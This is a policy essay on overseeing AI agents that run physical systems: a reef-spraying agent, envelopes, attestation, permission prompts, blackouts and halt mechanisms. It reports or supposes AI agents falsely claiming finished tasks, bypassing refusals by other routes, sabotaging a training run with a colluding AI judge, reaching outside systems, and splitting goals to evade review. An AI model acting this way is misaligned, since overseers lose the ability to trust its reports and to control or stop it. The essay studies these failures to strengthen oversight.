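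The effects of any new intervention are hard to forecast, and an AI agent's own behaviour adds to the uncertainty. An assessment can cover only foreseeable harms, and a witness before the Canadian Parliament feared that the unforeseeable harms of algorithms were quite a large group (openparliament.ca).

### An invented case: 300 sprayers over a reef

In this invented case, a reef authority tells an AI agent to keep the coral along a stretch of coast from overheating in summer. The agent controls one vessel, which sprays 100 litres of seawater a minute to brighten low clouds. The spraying rate is taken from the Royal Society's estimate for a global programme. Every hour, the agent uses a weather model it trained itself to decide where the vessel should go and how much it should spray. After a month, it concludes that one vessel is too few and plans a fleet of 300. It is an operator of the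 vessel it already has and an initiator of the other 299, because nobody asked for a fleet.

One vessel sprays about 5 tonnes of salt a day, or 600 tonnes over a 120-day summer. The full fleet would spray 180,000 tonnes. Most of that would fall back into the sea it came from, so the main worry is the effect on clouds. A fleet large enough to shade the reef might also change the rain on farms downwind.

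Screening works well for the single vessel, because its salt is gone within days and officials can reasonably clear it after a short study. It works badly if the agent then charters the other vessels one at a time, from different firms, and each passes on its own. The laws against splitting projects forbid this, but officials can apply them only if they know about the plan for 300 vessels. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the same difficulty in software, where the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Reviewers can, however, demand the agent's stored plans and logs, which are much easier to inspect than a company director's intentions.

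The authority might list fewer vessels, cleaner rivers, heat-tolerant coral and doing nothing as alternatives. An agent can simulate dozens of alternatives using little computing power, which should make this part of the study better than usual. But an agent equipped with sprayers may consider only different ways of spraying, so a person has to write the list. Doing nothing also needs a proper forecast, since the coral may die without intervention. IRGC calls for this kind of comparison between a future with the intervention and one without it in *A risk-risk assessment framework for Solar Radiation Modification* (2021).

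The statement of irreversible effects would look reassuring about the spray but less so about the spending on the fleet, since 300 specialised vessels are hard to sell and their crews would want to keep working. A human developer needs months to sign that many contracts, but the agent could do it in an afternoon, while officials were still reading the draft. The authority would have to freeze the agent's spending on the fleet until the review ended.

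Consultation depends on everyone commenting on the same plan. An agent that replans every hour produces 1,080 versions during a 45-day comment period. Residents could still comment usefully on things that don't change hourly, such as when the fish spawn, which waters are sacred, or how much rain the farms need.

The forecasts are a more serious weakness. The agent used its own model to choose the fleet and predict its effect on rainfall, and will use the same model to interpret the rain gauges. If the model underestimates how salt affects rain, the plan, the assessment and the monitoring will all contain the same error. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, notes that such assessments depend on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. Here, a weather institute with its own model could make a second forecast. Both forecasts should be numerical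 and made public before spraying starts, so that anyone can compare them with the actual rainfall.

The authority can refuse the fleet within its own waters, but unless it controls the agent's budget, it can't stop the agent from hiring vessels under another flag and spraying further out.

An AI operator could do better than a human one at monitoring, since every nozzle can record its position and flow each second. But agents have reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so the evidence should come from buoys and rain gauges that the agent can't write to.

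### Assessing the limits instead of the plan

The hourly replanning stops being a problem if the authority reviews the limits within which the agent may plan. The authority writes one assessment for a whole class of actions, here spraying sea salt from vessels over this reef, and uses it to set an operating envelope, as California does for driverless cars. The agent may change its plan any number of times within that envelope.

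An ordinary assessment predicts the effects of what the proponent expects to do, but specialists assessing an envelope have to consider the worst thing it allows. For the reef, that might be all 300 vessels spraying at full rate upwind of one river basin for a whole summer, though the agent may never do this. If the result is unacceptable, the authority can add a limit on how many vessels may gather in one place. Each added limit makes the agent safer but less able to find good plans nobody had thought of, which was part of the reason for using it.

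The envelope also needs a cap on the total salt sprayed over the season, because 300 vessels can each comply with a per-vessel limit while together spraying 300 times as much as one. The cap should cover every operator in the region, since two agents with 150 vessels each would have the same effect as one with 300. Meters on the pumps should measure the amount sprayed.

A cap like this needs a quantity that inspectors can measure. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) says carbon markets have one, and reports that emissions covered by the EU's scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. Tonnes of salt are at least as easy to count as tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they are a rough measure of harm, because the same amount may have no effect in dry air and a large effect under the right cloud.

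### Growing in stages

The envelope can start small and widen as evidence comes in. An invented schedule for the reef might look like this:

| Stage | Vessels | Salt cap per summer | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 tonnes | The sprayer works and the plume goes where both models predicted |
| 2 | 10 | 6,000 tonnes | Clouds are measurably brighter |
| 3 | 60 | 36,000 tonnes | The reef is cooler and rainfall on the farms is within the forecast range |
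| 4 | 300 | 180,000 tonnes | The authority renews its approval every summer |

A stage has to be large enough to teach something. Suppose the vessels spray on some days and not on others, chosen at random, and scientists compare the sunlight reaching the reef. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires about

n = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

days of each kind, where d is the effect of spraying and s is the natural variation from day to day. If s is 20% and the fleet dims the sunlight by 5%, n is 256, so the comparison takes 512 days, or more than four summers. With a dimming of 10% it takes 128 days, just over one summer. Doubling the effect cuts the time to a quarter. Weather also tends to persist from one day to the next, which makes the real figures somewhat higher.

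So the smallest stage isn't necessarily the most cautious. The reef could deteriorate during four summers with a fleet too small to learn anything from, and officials might then panic and approve the large fleet. It would be better to make each stage as large as the authority could safely undo.

Each stage also needs a stopping rule, written before the stage begins, such as a pause if rainfall on the farms drops below the forecast range. The rule has to allow for false alarms. If the chance of one is 1% each day, the chance of at least one in a 120-day summer is 70%. It is therefore better to pause and investigate quickly than to cancel the programme. Pausing also does little harm in the early stages, when the reef does not yet depend on the spray.

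Staging answers part of the objection that waiting for review causes deaths. But there is no time for a public hearing if a marine heatwave arrives in the middle of a stage, or a flood threatens a town with AI-controlled pumps. For such emergencies, the authority can decide in advance what the agent may do, such as double the spraying for ten days, and review its actions afterwards. People already approve emergency plans for dams this way. The agent should not declare the emergency itself, because doing so would give it more freedom. A measured water temperature could trigger these emergency permissions instead.

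Ordinary review also causes delay, though most American energy projects avoid the slowest kind. The Regulatory Review's *Is it Time to Reform a Landmark U.S. Environmental Law?* cites David Adelman's figure that 95% of these projects between 2010 and 2021 had either no federal review or only a streamlined one.

### What human approval catches

A simpler safeguard would be to have a person approve each of the agent's plans. With 300 vessels replanning hourly, that would mean 7,200 approvals a day. At one minute each, the approvals would keep 15 people busy for eight hours without a break. Evidence from software suggests that most of these reviewers would soon stop reading the plans.

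Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how well users review them. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which one request per session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

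People stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to just under 90%. But Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the classifier, and testers in an artificial environment may care less than people working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

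People do better when they have less to decide and the description is plain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. When a model filtered the requests first, 54% were blocked.

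A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and mostly said yes when the assistant asked. The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the exact differences may not be reliable. But the result still matters for operating envelopes. If the reef agent only has to ask permission when it reaches the salt cap, the cap will probably not hold, so reaching it has to stop the pumps.

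Other research points to the same causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 user reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve everything automatically because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only constant prompts or an AI reviewer that users have little control over. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone and require extra confirmation if it can't.

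In that study, one user turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, leaving the user unsure whether it still respected the limit. An agent that is refused a vessel in one port might likewise try the next port. A refusal should therefore cover the purpose as well as the particular request, and repeated refusals should bring in a person. Anthropic's tool similarly returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row.

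These are reasons to ask people to decide on the reef project only when the fleet moves from one stage to the next. They would then make three large decisions over several years, plus the yearly renewals, and each could have its own evidence and hearing. Users of Anthropic's tool evidently read the plans it proposes, since they reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons of taste.

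### Attestation at the moment of action

Months may pass between approving a stage and launching its last vessel, and the facts may change in the meantime. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes checking the facts just before each important action. A pharmacist doesn't ask how a doctor reasoned but does require a valid licence and prescription. In the same way, the agent may plan however it likes but can't carry out a listed action by itself. It has to go through four steps:

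1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A control service called the hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects an attestation from each of several independent sources. Each source checks one fact and signs its answer with its own cryptographic key. The signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
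4. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a permission for that action alone. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

The agent can't forge an attestation because it doesn't have the keys, and it can't reuse an old one because the identifier won't match. Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype and illustrates the method with software releases and prescriptions for controlled drugs.

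On the reef, launching the eleventh vessel might require four attestations: one from the regulator that it has approved stage 3, one from a public register that the season's salt is below the cap, one from a marine institute that its latest survey found no damage, and one from the weather service that the wind is not blowing towards the farms. The wind attestation might expire after an hour and the survey attestation after a month. The hub also issues a signed receipt for each completed action, which can serve as evidence for a later one. For example, the eleventh launch could require receipts for inspections of the first ten vessels.

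Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signature proves who made a statement, but not that it is true, so a bribed or hacked source defeats its part of the check. An expiry time shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't close it, so the wind may still change within the hour. The rule itself may be wrong. Collecting the evidence also takes too much time and money for routine decisions. A fleet of 300 would make 864,000 hourly decisions in a summer, so attestation suits the launches and the envelope has to govern the rest.

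Plan review also can't stop an agent from dividing a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. The register of total salt helps on the reef because the cap counts the salt from every step, but this works only because somebody foresaw that salt was the quantity to track. DeBardeleben recommends a separate audit over long periods to check whether a series of individually reasonable actions is steadily widening the agent's powers or making its work harder to undo.

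Forecasts are another difficulty because no one can attest to next year's rainfall the way the weather service can attest to today's wind. The proposal lets an agent run approved software and prove that a result came from it, so the regulator could require the agent to use a registered rainfall model instead of its own. That would prevent the agent from choosing a model that favors its plan, though the registered model might still be wrong.

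### Who decides which actions count

Attestation applies only to actions on the list. Salfeld-Nebgen lets the organisation decide which actions to list, and the organisation has a reason to keep the list short.

Agents use thousands of tools, which is a reason to have an AI sort them. Yan tested a language model that read each tool's description and assigned it to categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, rules that used these labels to block whole categories missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The rate could be lower in practice because the test deliberately included difficult tools, or higher because it included no deceptive descriptions.

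For physical interventions, controlling the equipment is a better starting point. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds physical assets much easier to govern than knowledge or software. A regulator could list equipment by what it can do, such as any pump that can spray more than a certain amount of salt into the air, and require each listed machine to have a lock that opens only with the hub's permission. This also catches an unknown initiator, as long as it needs listed equipment. This approach fails if the agent can get the same result from many small, unlisted machines.

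### When the reviewer uses the same AI

An overworked official may well ask an AI to check an assessment that the agent's own model may have written. In the United States, a presidential memorandum told agencies to "make maximum use of technology" in environmental review. Mondaq's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* discusses this instruction alongside cuts in agency staff.

Suppose a competent reviewer misses 10% of the errors in an assessment. If the reviewer shares the author's blind spots for a proportion c of the errors, the share it misses is

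c + (1 − c) × 0.1

When c is 30%, the reviewer misses 37%. A second reviewer of the same kind reduces this only to 30.7%, and adding more cannot bring it below 30%. A reviewer with different blind spots could, which is a reason to use a model from another developer, though models trained on similar text will still share many weaknesses.

Copies may also share motives. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. DeBardeleben concludes that a reviewer needs a different task, different information or a separate implementation, and that the process proposing an action should never be its only approver. In the reef case, one group could try to show that the fleet will harm the farms, using rainfall data that the agent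 did not supply.

### Who speaks for the people affected

The reef authority can represent the interests of the reef, but not those of the farmers downwind, the fishing crews, the Indigenous owners of the coast or a neighbouring country. Jinnah and Dove find that scientists and others in the Global North have largely driven the governance of solar geoengineering, although the communities most vulnerable to climate change are mostly elsewhere. An agent told to protect a reef has no reason to correct this imbalance unless it is instructed to.

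In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose letting affected people authorise or halt an agent directly. Verified individuals spend a special currency for or against the agent, and the result determines how much computing power it receives for the next period, after which the permission expires. To measure support, the method adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who give 4 each count as (5 × 2)² = 100, and one opponent who gives 36 counts as 36, so the agent continues even though the opponent spent more than the supporters combined. Starting an agent requires a larger margin of support than continuing it, and no vote can raise the agent above a safety ceiling set by outsiders.

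Favouring breadth keeps a rich opponent or supporter from buying the result. It is less attractive if the five supporters run dive boats and the lone opponent is a farmer about to lose a harvest. The method also deliberately does not cover catastrophic or irreversible harm, so on the reef it could govern the spraying but not a lasting change in rainfall. Chandra and colleagues consider manipulation the main unsolved problem. An agent whose computing power depends on a vote could learn to influence the voters, and one with an email account could write to each of them personally.

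Neither the Kiruna nor the Alameda team consulted residents before arranging its climate trial, and both trials were abandoned. Their experience suggests that if the reef agent's owners are considering expansion at all, they should publish the plan for 300 vessels before the first one sails and ask for consent while refusing is still easy. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) draws on several technologies to reach a similar conclusion, that engagement has to come early enough to shape the direction of the work. People should run the consultation and write the summary of objections themselves rather than leave it to the agent.

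Some quiet trials in this record went ahead without opposition, while open ones were cancelled. An agent studying this history for ways to get its sprayers approved might reasonably infer that it should disclose less. Disclosure therefore can't depend on the agent's judgement. The hub could refuse every launch that isn't listed in a public register, so that keeping a project secret would stop it instead of helping it.

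### Whether climate governance is a poor model

Some critics reject the whole comparison between AI and climate, partly because of speed. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its risks may also be global and irreversible, but some experts expect catastrophe within years rather than decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI involves more diverse actors and more immediate competition. It contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, which had clear scientific agreement on the danger, substitutes for the banned chemicals and money for poorer countries.

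Climate governance also has a weak record. Perlo (2025) observes in *After Paris* that the Paris Agreement's commitments have failed to avert warming. Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* objects to environmental review in particular, arguing that it presumes projects guilty until proven innocent and has made it harder to build in America. It says that extending such review to software would repeat the mistake in an industry that changes much faster.

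These are good reasons not to copy climate treaties into a general law on AI, but they are weaker reasons not to review physical interventions. A sprayer has an obvious envelope, unlike an office assistant, and the clouds respond to the salt in the same way whoever ordered the spraying. The presumption of guilt is also easier to defend when a mistake could last for decades than when it produces a faulty invoice. Peterson (2026), in *Readiness Is Not a Destination*, sees AI and solar geoengineering facing similar questions about deciding under uncertainty and keeping the public involved, which is a weaker claim than that the same institutions would suit both.

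An agent's planning speed matters less when it has to build something first. 300 vessels take years to order, fit out and crew, which leaves time for hearings and staged approvals. An agent that controls a million heat pumps already has its equipment in place, so only a review finished before someone connected it to the pumps can restrain it.

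## Stopping an AI system that a physical system depends on

Once someone has connected an agent to equipment, the main remaining safeguard is the ability to switch the agent off. In most office buildings, switching it off does little harm because ordinary thermostats take over, and at worst the building is cold for a morning. It becomes dangerous when the equipment needs constant decisions, the agent's last instructions soon go out of date, and nobody else can take over in time.

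### A grid, a water network and an aerosol programme

A termination shock happens only if a hidden problem keeps growing, the intervention's effect fades faster than the problem does, and nothing replaces the intervention within the buffer time. The table applies these conditions to three systems operated by an AI.

| System | Hidden, growing problem | How long the last instructions stay safe | Possible replacement |
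|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Little, apart from dependence on the agent | Minutes to an hour or so | Control-room staff, if they have kept the skill |
| Water network | Sometimes, such as neglected pipes | Hours to about a day | Staff at the pumps and valves |
| Aerosol programme | Masked warming | Months | Crews repeating the old flight schedule |

On a power grid, supply and demand constantly diverge, but the operator corrects each gap as it arises, so no backlog builds up over the years. Water companies have more time to react, because their tanks often hold about a day's supply, but they may build up a hidden backlog. Suppose an agent lowers the pressure at night to keep old pipes from bursting, and the company therefore postpones replacing them. If stopping the agent returns the pumps to constant pressure, several years' worth of bursts may happen within weeks.

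The aerosol programme hides the most underlying change, but it may be the easiest to run without its AI. Stopping the software leaves the particles in the air, and crews could repeat the previous year's flights. The planet would then warm only by the amount that new greenhouse gases add in a year, about 0.025 °C at the recent rate. But if only the agent can fly the aircraft, stopping it also grounds the fleet. Other countries would then have several months to resume the releases, by Parker and Irvine's estimate.

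The comparison with termination shock is weakest for the grid, because the damage from a blackout barely grows with the number of years the agent has been running, and engineers can usually restore power within a day or so. They can also restart a halted agent in minutes, but they can't use that remedy if they halted it because they distrusted it.

### How dependence grows

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, then expect people to take over when the automation fails. These operators lose skill through lack of practice, but they need more skill than before because they take over only when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.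 Someone who replaces a halted agent has to learn this while already in charge. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Later studies suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Grid dispatchers rely heavily on similar thinking skills, so they might remember how to open a circuit breaker but not know which one to open.

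Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop, but if the AI caused all of it, the doctors lost skill within months.

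Dependence also grows when equipment is changed to suit the agent. If an agent forecasts electricity demand accurately, the grid needs fewer power stations on standby. This saves money, and each year without trouble makes the smaller reserve look safer. But that reserve is large enough only while forecasts stay that accurate. People who took over with worse forecasts would need the old reserve, and power stations that had since closed couldn't supply it.

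If many sites use the same model, they can all fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many machines stayed down until someone repaired them by hand.

Suppose 50 water companies share three relief crews, and each company's AI fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, more than three companies need a crew on only about one day in 600. If all 50 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, 47 companies have no crew on one day in 100. Each company's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so a company that checked only its own records would not notice the difference.

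### Thirty minutes of safety, twenty to take over

Suppose an AI agent sets how much each power station on a regional grid produces. If operators halt the agent, the stations stay at their last settings, and the gap between their output and demand grows by 20 megawatts a minute. Automatic reserves can cover a gap of up to 600 megawatts, so the grid is safe for 600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes.

Trained staff take 5 minutes to respond to the alarm, then begin checks that would take one person an hour. Four people splitting the checks evenly finish in 15 minutes, so the takeover lasts 20 minutes, with 10 minutes to spare. The table shows how these times change as the company saves money.

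| Situation | Safe time | Takeover time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW of reserves, four staff | 30 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| 600 MW, three staff | 30 min | 25 min | 5 min |
| 480 MW, four staff | 24 min | 20 min | 4 min |
| 480 MW, three staff | 24 min | 25 min | −1 min |
| 480 MW, two staff | 24 min | 35 min | −11 min |
| 480 MW, two staff who work 50% slower from lack of practice | 24 min | 50 min | −26 min |

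A safe halt is still possible after losing one member of staff or a fifth of the reserves, but not after losing both. Different managers may well make the two cuts, each having calculated that their own is harmless by itself.

A shortfall does not have to mean a total blackout. The staff can disconnect 20 megawatts of customers for each minute they are late. For the 11-minute shortfall, that is 220 megawatts, or about 220,000 homes using a kilowatt each. This requires a list of customers prepared beforehand, and it assumes that the trouble grows steadily, although real grids can also fail in sudden cascades.

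Takeover times also vary, so a team that is fast enough on average will sometimes be too late. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, four staff miss the 30-minute limit in about 2% of halts and three staff miss it in 16%. The time of day matters even more. If demand drifts by 5 megawatts a minute at night, the original reserves last two hours. If it drifts by 40 during the evening peak, they last 15 minutes, and even the full team is too late. Engineers can schedule a planned halt for the night, but an agent may start to misbehave during the evening peak.

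### Ukraine in 2015

There is no well-known case of a large network losing an AI operator, so the best evidence comes from failures with other causes. On 23 December 2015, attackers used legitimate credentials to control circuit breakers remotely at three Ukrainian power companies. They cut power to more than 225,000 customers, according to ICS-CERT (2016), the US government's response team for industrial control systems.

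The attackers disconnected 30 substations at one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). They had also damaged the equipment that relayed commands to substations, so the companies switched to manual operation and sent crews to close breakers by hand. This restored the supply quickly, but more than seven weeks later ICS-CERT reported that the companies were still running under constraints.

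The attack's small scale made manual recovery easier. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, rated the attack's effect on the power system as low because it reached only a small share of Ukraine's consumers. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive, ten crews can deal with 30 substations in three hours, but 3,000 substations would need 1,000 crews to finish in the same time. The equipment also has to allow manual operation, and Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* (2016) that many American control systems had no such fallback.

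### Spain and Portugal in 2025

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, wind and solar plants disconnected as voltage rose across Spain. These plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and triggered the next. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, according to the Expert Panel's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The last link to France failed 27 seconds later, and more than 50 million people lost power.

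Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the voltage rose too fast for staff to connect the rest by hand. They had switched off some of the unconnected reactors only minutes earlier, because the voltage was low. The panel recommended automating the reactors. Part of the remedy for depending on automation is therefore to add simple, local automation that can work without the AI.

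Thin voltage margins, which no AI had chosen, also contributed to the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in most of Europe, while some generators had to stay connected only up to 435. The emergency systems worked as intended but failed to stop the collapse, because their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, not for excess voltage. An AI operator's fallback could fail in the same way if the AI were halted in conditions nobody had planned for.

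Recovery took most of a day. After a total blackout, engineers start a few power stations that need no outside supply, build small powered areas around them, and join these areas together. Power Peak Digest counts eight such areas working in Spain by 15:30. Several other attempts failed, and engineers had to power those regions from their neighbours. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that almost half of the affected area had been reconnected by 22:00. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. At least seven people died from indirect effects of the blackout, three of them poisoned by fumes from emergency generators.

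Some of the obstacles to restarting the grid would also hamper people taking over from an AI. Voice communications failed at local grid companies and power stations, some of the starter stations would not start, and rooftop solar panels that nobody could control destabilised the small powered areas. A million heat pumps waiting for instructions from a halted agent could cause similar instability if they all came back on at once. The panel wants voice links that last 24 hours without public networks, as well as realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, though that is a long gap for control room staff who never run the grid by hand.

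### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its models from training to release. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company stops a research job with a central system that cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

To halt a job, monitoring software sends the job's identifier to the central system. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Temporarily stored permissions delay the halt, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software running the model refuses every request if the central system breaks down or someone turns it off or tampers with it. The halt also works when a researcher's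 own program has no stop function.

Stopping an AI system works well in research, because halting a training run partway harms nobody outside the company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent working on a search task reached an outside chatbot. A utility could not leave its grid without an operator for that long.

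The September case also shows that deciding to stop an AI system can take hours, even if the halt itself takes only 35 seconds. Monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job until about two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

On a grid, even 35 seconds can be too long, because the Iberian cascade went from its first large loss to complete separation in 27 seconds. Cutting off the model's output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A pump stays at the speed the agent last set, and a chartered ship keeps sailing. Refusing all requests when the control system breaks is also risky for a utility, because a fault in the off switch could then cause an outage.

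The developer's caution might also cause trouble. Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in a model that runs 50 utilities and withdraws it everywhere within a minute. The decision may be right, but operators at all 50 utilities would have to take over at the same moment.

### A halt that keeps the lights on

The operator of a physical system therefore needs a safe default state, with settings that the equipment can follow without the agent. Each controller could accept the agent's commands only while it holds a recent permission, and return to a conservative schedule when the permission expires. Morabito and Tatipamula argue for a similar division of work, in which quick reactions happen on the machine and the cloud supplies strategy and learning. The right default depends on the system. At a waterworks, it might be a fixed chemical dose per litre, with float switches refilling the tanks.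 For an aerosol fleet, the safe default is last year's flight schedule, because grounding the aircraft would be dangerous.

People also need to practice running the system by hand, as CISA and its partners advise. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that wasn't practical. The cost can be modest. If manual operation uses 2% more fuel, one day of it each month adds about 0.07% to the annual fuel bill. With real drills, the company can also measure how long a takeover lasts instead of guessing.

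A second supplier protects against the first one's bankruptcy, price rises or faulty model, but only if the second supplier's system uses a different model and can control the same equipment. Morabito and Tatipamula warn that agents' identities, safety mechanisms and interfaces may become locked into one company's products. A utility can reduce this risk by owning the interface to its pumps and breakers and making every supplier use it.

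With these in place, a planned replacement can go in stages:

1. The new operator, human or AI, makes decisions for a month without controlling anything, and engineers compare them with the old agent's decisions.
2. It takes over one district at a quiet hour, with the old agent on standby.
3. It runs that district through several daily peaks.
4. It takes on the other districts one at a time.
5. Engineers cancel the old agent's access.

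An emergency halt has to follow a different order. If people suspect the agent of misbehaving, leaving it in control of most of the grid for weeks would be reckless. They should first switch to the default, then cancel the agent's access, and then bring in the replacement district by district. They should read the state of the grid from the grid's sensors, not from the agent's handover note.

### Backups that make an AI harder to end

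A system that is costly to stop is harder to correct. Suppose halting an AI agent that helps run a power grid would cost €10 million in extra fuel and disconnected customers, and a suspected fault would do €500 million of damage if it were real. A manager who compares expected costs should halt the agent only if the chance of a real fault exceeds 2%. If good backups reduce the cost of a halt to €1 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%, so the manager can act on much weaker suspicions.

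This is a strong argument for backups, but the kind of backup matters. If a second AI takes over within seconds, each halt barely disrupts the power supply. But the staff never have to take over, so they lose their skills even faster, and if a city wants to end AI control altogether, two suppliers now have a reason to object. Spare aerosol fleets similarly make it harder for a country harmed by the cooling to get it stopped.

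Trained staff and simple local controllers can keep the electricity flowing without the AI, but they can't replace every agent. People could perhaps dispatch a few dozen power stations by hand, but not a million household batteries. A utility that relied on such batteries would have to build simpler reserves before it could stop using the AI, which might take years. Keeping the old power stations is much easier than rebuilding them later.

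Making an agent easy to stop can also make it easier for attackers to stop. The attackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine used the power companies' own remote controls, and attackers could misuse a switch that halts the agent operating a grid in the same way. A safe default limits the damage from a halt, whether it is malicious or justified.

Companies will be tempted to cut staff and reserves they seldom use. A regulator could require a surprise halt every year and insist that the takeover be complete with at least a third of the safe time left. The grid in the worked example would just pass at first, with 10 of its 30 minutes to spare. It would fail if the company cut one member of staff or a fifth of its reserves, but at that point a halt would still be safe and the company could still reverse the cut.
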